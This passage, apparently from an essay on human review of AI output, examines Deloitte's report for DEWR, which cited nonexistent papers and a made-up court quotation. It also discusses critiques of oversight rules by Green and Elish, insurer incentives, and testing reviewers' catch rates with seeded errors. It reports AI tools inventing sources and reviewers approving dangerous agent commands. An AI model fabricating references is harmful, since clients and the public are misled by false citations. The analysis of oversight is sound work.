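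Deloitte had trained the whole team to check AI output against source material. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. CFO Dive, a trade publication, reports that the published report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A welfare academic noticed many errors and contacted a journalist at the *Australian Financial Review*, according to an enquiry that DEWR forwarded to Deloitte.

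A reviewer could have found many of these errors by looking up each reference. Untrained people caught most errors of this kind in the emissions experiment, where the evidence was on the same screen. Deloitte's reviewers had a source list to check the finished citations against, but they would have had to check every reference. Perhaps they took less care because formatting citations at the end of a project seemed routine. The academic may have had the advantage of knowing the field well enough to recognise that a book did not exist.

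Deloitte did not disclose enough to calculate what share of the errors its reviewers caught. The newspaper found dozens of incorrect citations, but the firm did not say how many its staff had corrected before publication. If the reviewers missed 40 errors, for example, they would have caught 60% of the total if they had corrected 60, but only 20% if they had corrected 10.

Deloitte's explanation also changed. In September, it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output and missed some errors. In October, its chief executive took responsibility in a letter of apology to DEWR because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements may be true, if staff did a quick check when the rules required a thorough one, but they suggest different remedies. The firm needs to enforce its process if the process was sound and staff skipped it, but needs a different process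 if staff followed it and still missed dozens of false references.

Deloitte reviewed the report again and issued a corrected version dated 26 September. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that a further corrected version replaced it on 3 February 2026. DEWR does not say what that version corrected or whether AI had caused the mistakes. Still, the report needed more corrections after a review done solely to find errors.

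Deloitte repaid about A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee, according to a newspaper story reposted by Media Dragon (2025). The partner responsible for the report was leaving, and officials said they might seek further repayments if the firm had breached the government's supplier code. The public therefore paid for most of a report that DEWR had to replace twice. DEWR maintained that the recommendations were unaffected, but a critic quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) argued that nobody could trust them because AI had done the core analysis. To settle that dispute, someone would have to recheck the analysis of the computer code, not just correct the references, and errors in that analysis would be much harder for an outsider to see.

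### Two arguments against relying on a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. A government agency can then use the promise of oversight to justify a flawed algorithm that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to prevent it.

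Green wrote about governments, but company managers can reason the same way. They may approve an unreliable agent because a person will check its work, without asking how many errors that person catches. Green's argument is strongest for work such as approving a coding agent's commands, where Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous ones. It is weaker where reviewers can easily compare the output with the evidence, because people can catch most errors of that kind. Whether an oversight rule gives false reassurance therefore depends on the share of errors reviewers catch, which few organisations know.

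Green's remedy takes this into account. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. A private employer has no comparable public process, but it could require the same evidence from any manager who wanted to introduce an agent.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Many accounts blamed the pilots, but automation had left them with little practice at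 flying by hand in such conditions.

The same could happen to a developer who approves an agent's command to delete a live database after approving hundreds of harmless ones that day. The record would show the developer's name beside the approval, but probably not who had chosen the agent, given it access to the database or decided that one person could answer that many prompts. Dismissing the developer would leave these causes of the error in place.

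Elish's argument does not excuse every reviewer, because blame should depend on how much control the person had. A reviewer who knew the subject and had an hour to read a document but approved it unread deserves some of the blame. Deloitte's partner led the project and could presumably have insisted on a check of every reference, so the partner's departure is not a clear example of a moral crumple zone. The departure of a junior employee who had run the citations through ChatGPT on a manager's instructions would have been a better example.

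### The case for a named reviewer

Supporters of oversight rules can reply that somebody has to be responsible, and that an AI agent cannot be. If no person has approved a decision, a worker who loses a promotion may not know whom to ask for an explanation or who can reverse it. A named reviewer gives the worker someone who can do both, even if that reviewer misses many errors the first time. Responsibility also gives the reviewer a reason to read carefully. One accounting professor told CFO Dive that an AI agent's work needs the same review as work by an intern or a new employee, and a professional who signs off an intern's work normally answers for it.

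This is a good reason to name a person who can correct mistakes, but it isn't evidence that the person will prevent them. In the Deloitte case, an outsider found the errors. DEWR could demand a correction and a partial refund because of its contract with the firm, which it would have had no matter who reviewed the citations. The comparison with an intern is also imperfect, because an intern who cannot find a reference will usually leave a gap or ask for help, while an AI tool may cite a book that does not exist.

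Organisations can keep the benefits of a named reviewer without putting all the blame on that person. The reviewer would have the power to correct individual outputs. The organisation would answer for whether the reviewer had enough time, evidence and training to find the errors, and for the harm when they did not. The AI Act partly follows this division, since it places oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer.

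### Making review worth something to an insurer

Clients might also reward firms whose reviewers catch errors, if they could identify them. Bauer models a firm that tries to prove its reviewers catch errors by promising to compensate clients for any that get through. Suppose two firms use an agent that is wrong in 1% of jobs. One firm's reviewers miss 20% of the errors and the other's miss 80%. If each firm promises $100,000 for every missed error, and clients can prove every one, the promise costs the better firm an average of $200 per job and the worse firm $800. The worse firm may not be able to afford the same promise, so making it is some evidence that a firm's reviewers catch errors.

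Insurance can weaken this signal. If an insurer covers 90% of each payment and charges both firms the same premium, the difference in their costs falls from $600 per job to $60. If the insurer instead audits each firm and charges each a fair premium, the difference returns to $600. In Bauer's model, extra insurance widens the range of jobs for which such a promise separates good firms from bad ones only if the insurer checks how well the firms catch errors.

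The model is theoretical, and in practice clients often cannot prove that a missed error caused their loss. But insurers are already changing their terms. Bauer reports that some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026, while specialist policies appeared with limits in the tens of millions. An insurer offering a specialist policy could ask for measured catch rates without waiting for legislation.

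### What a rule on catch rates would need

Airport security has a precedent for such a rule. European screeners who detect too few projected threats must have extra training, so their employers have to measure detection and act on the result. A similar rule for AI agents would first have to define an error and set a tolerance for each serious kind. The catch rate an organisation needs depends on its tolerance and on how often its agent is wrong, so a single rate for all work would make little sense, and the rule would also have to require organisations to measure their agents' error rates.

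The rule would also have to specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose an organisation tests its reviewers with 100 seeded errors and must show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 80% of errors. The reviewers would have to catch at least 87 of the 100. Reviewers whose true catch rate was 90% would still fail about one test in eight. A small employer might never have enough work for such a test, so the rule could let it pool results with similar organisations or limit its agent to reversible actions.

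Whoever runs the test should have no stake in a good result. Deloitte could decide for itself whether its review had been adequate until a journalist contacted it, and a firm that tested its own reviewers could choose errors that were easy to catch. An independent auditor would need to choose the seeded errors and recheck a sample of approved work. The auditor would also need to count false alarms, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting everything. The organisation would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the agent, the work or the time allowed for each review, and often enough to notice if reviewers were losing their skills.

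If reviewers caught too few errors in the test, the organisation would have to give them more time, restrict what the agent could do or stop using it for that work. The rule should prevent managers from dismissing the lowest-scoring reviewers instead, because that would create new moral crumple zones and give reviewers a reason to hide their mistakes. If an employer in the EU used an AI system to evaluate individual reviewers, that system could itself be high-risk under the AI Act, in which case it would also need human oversight.
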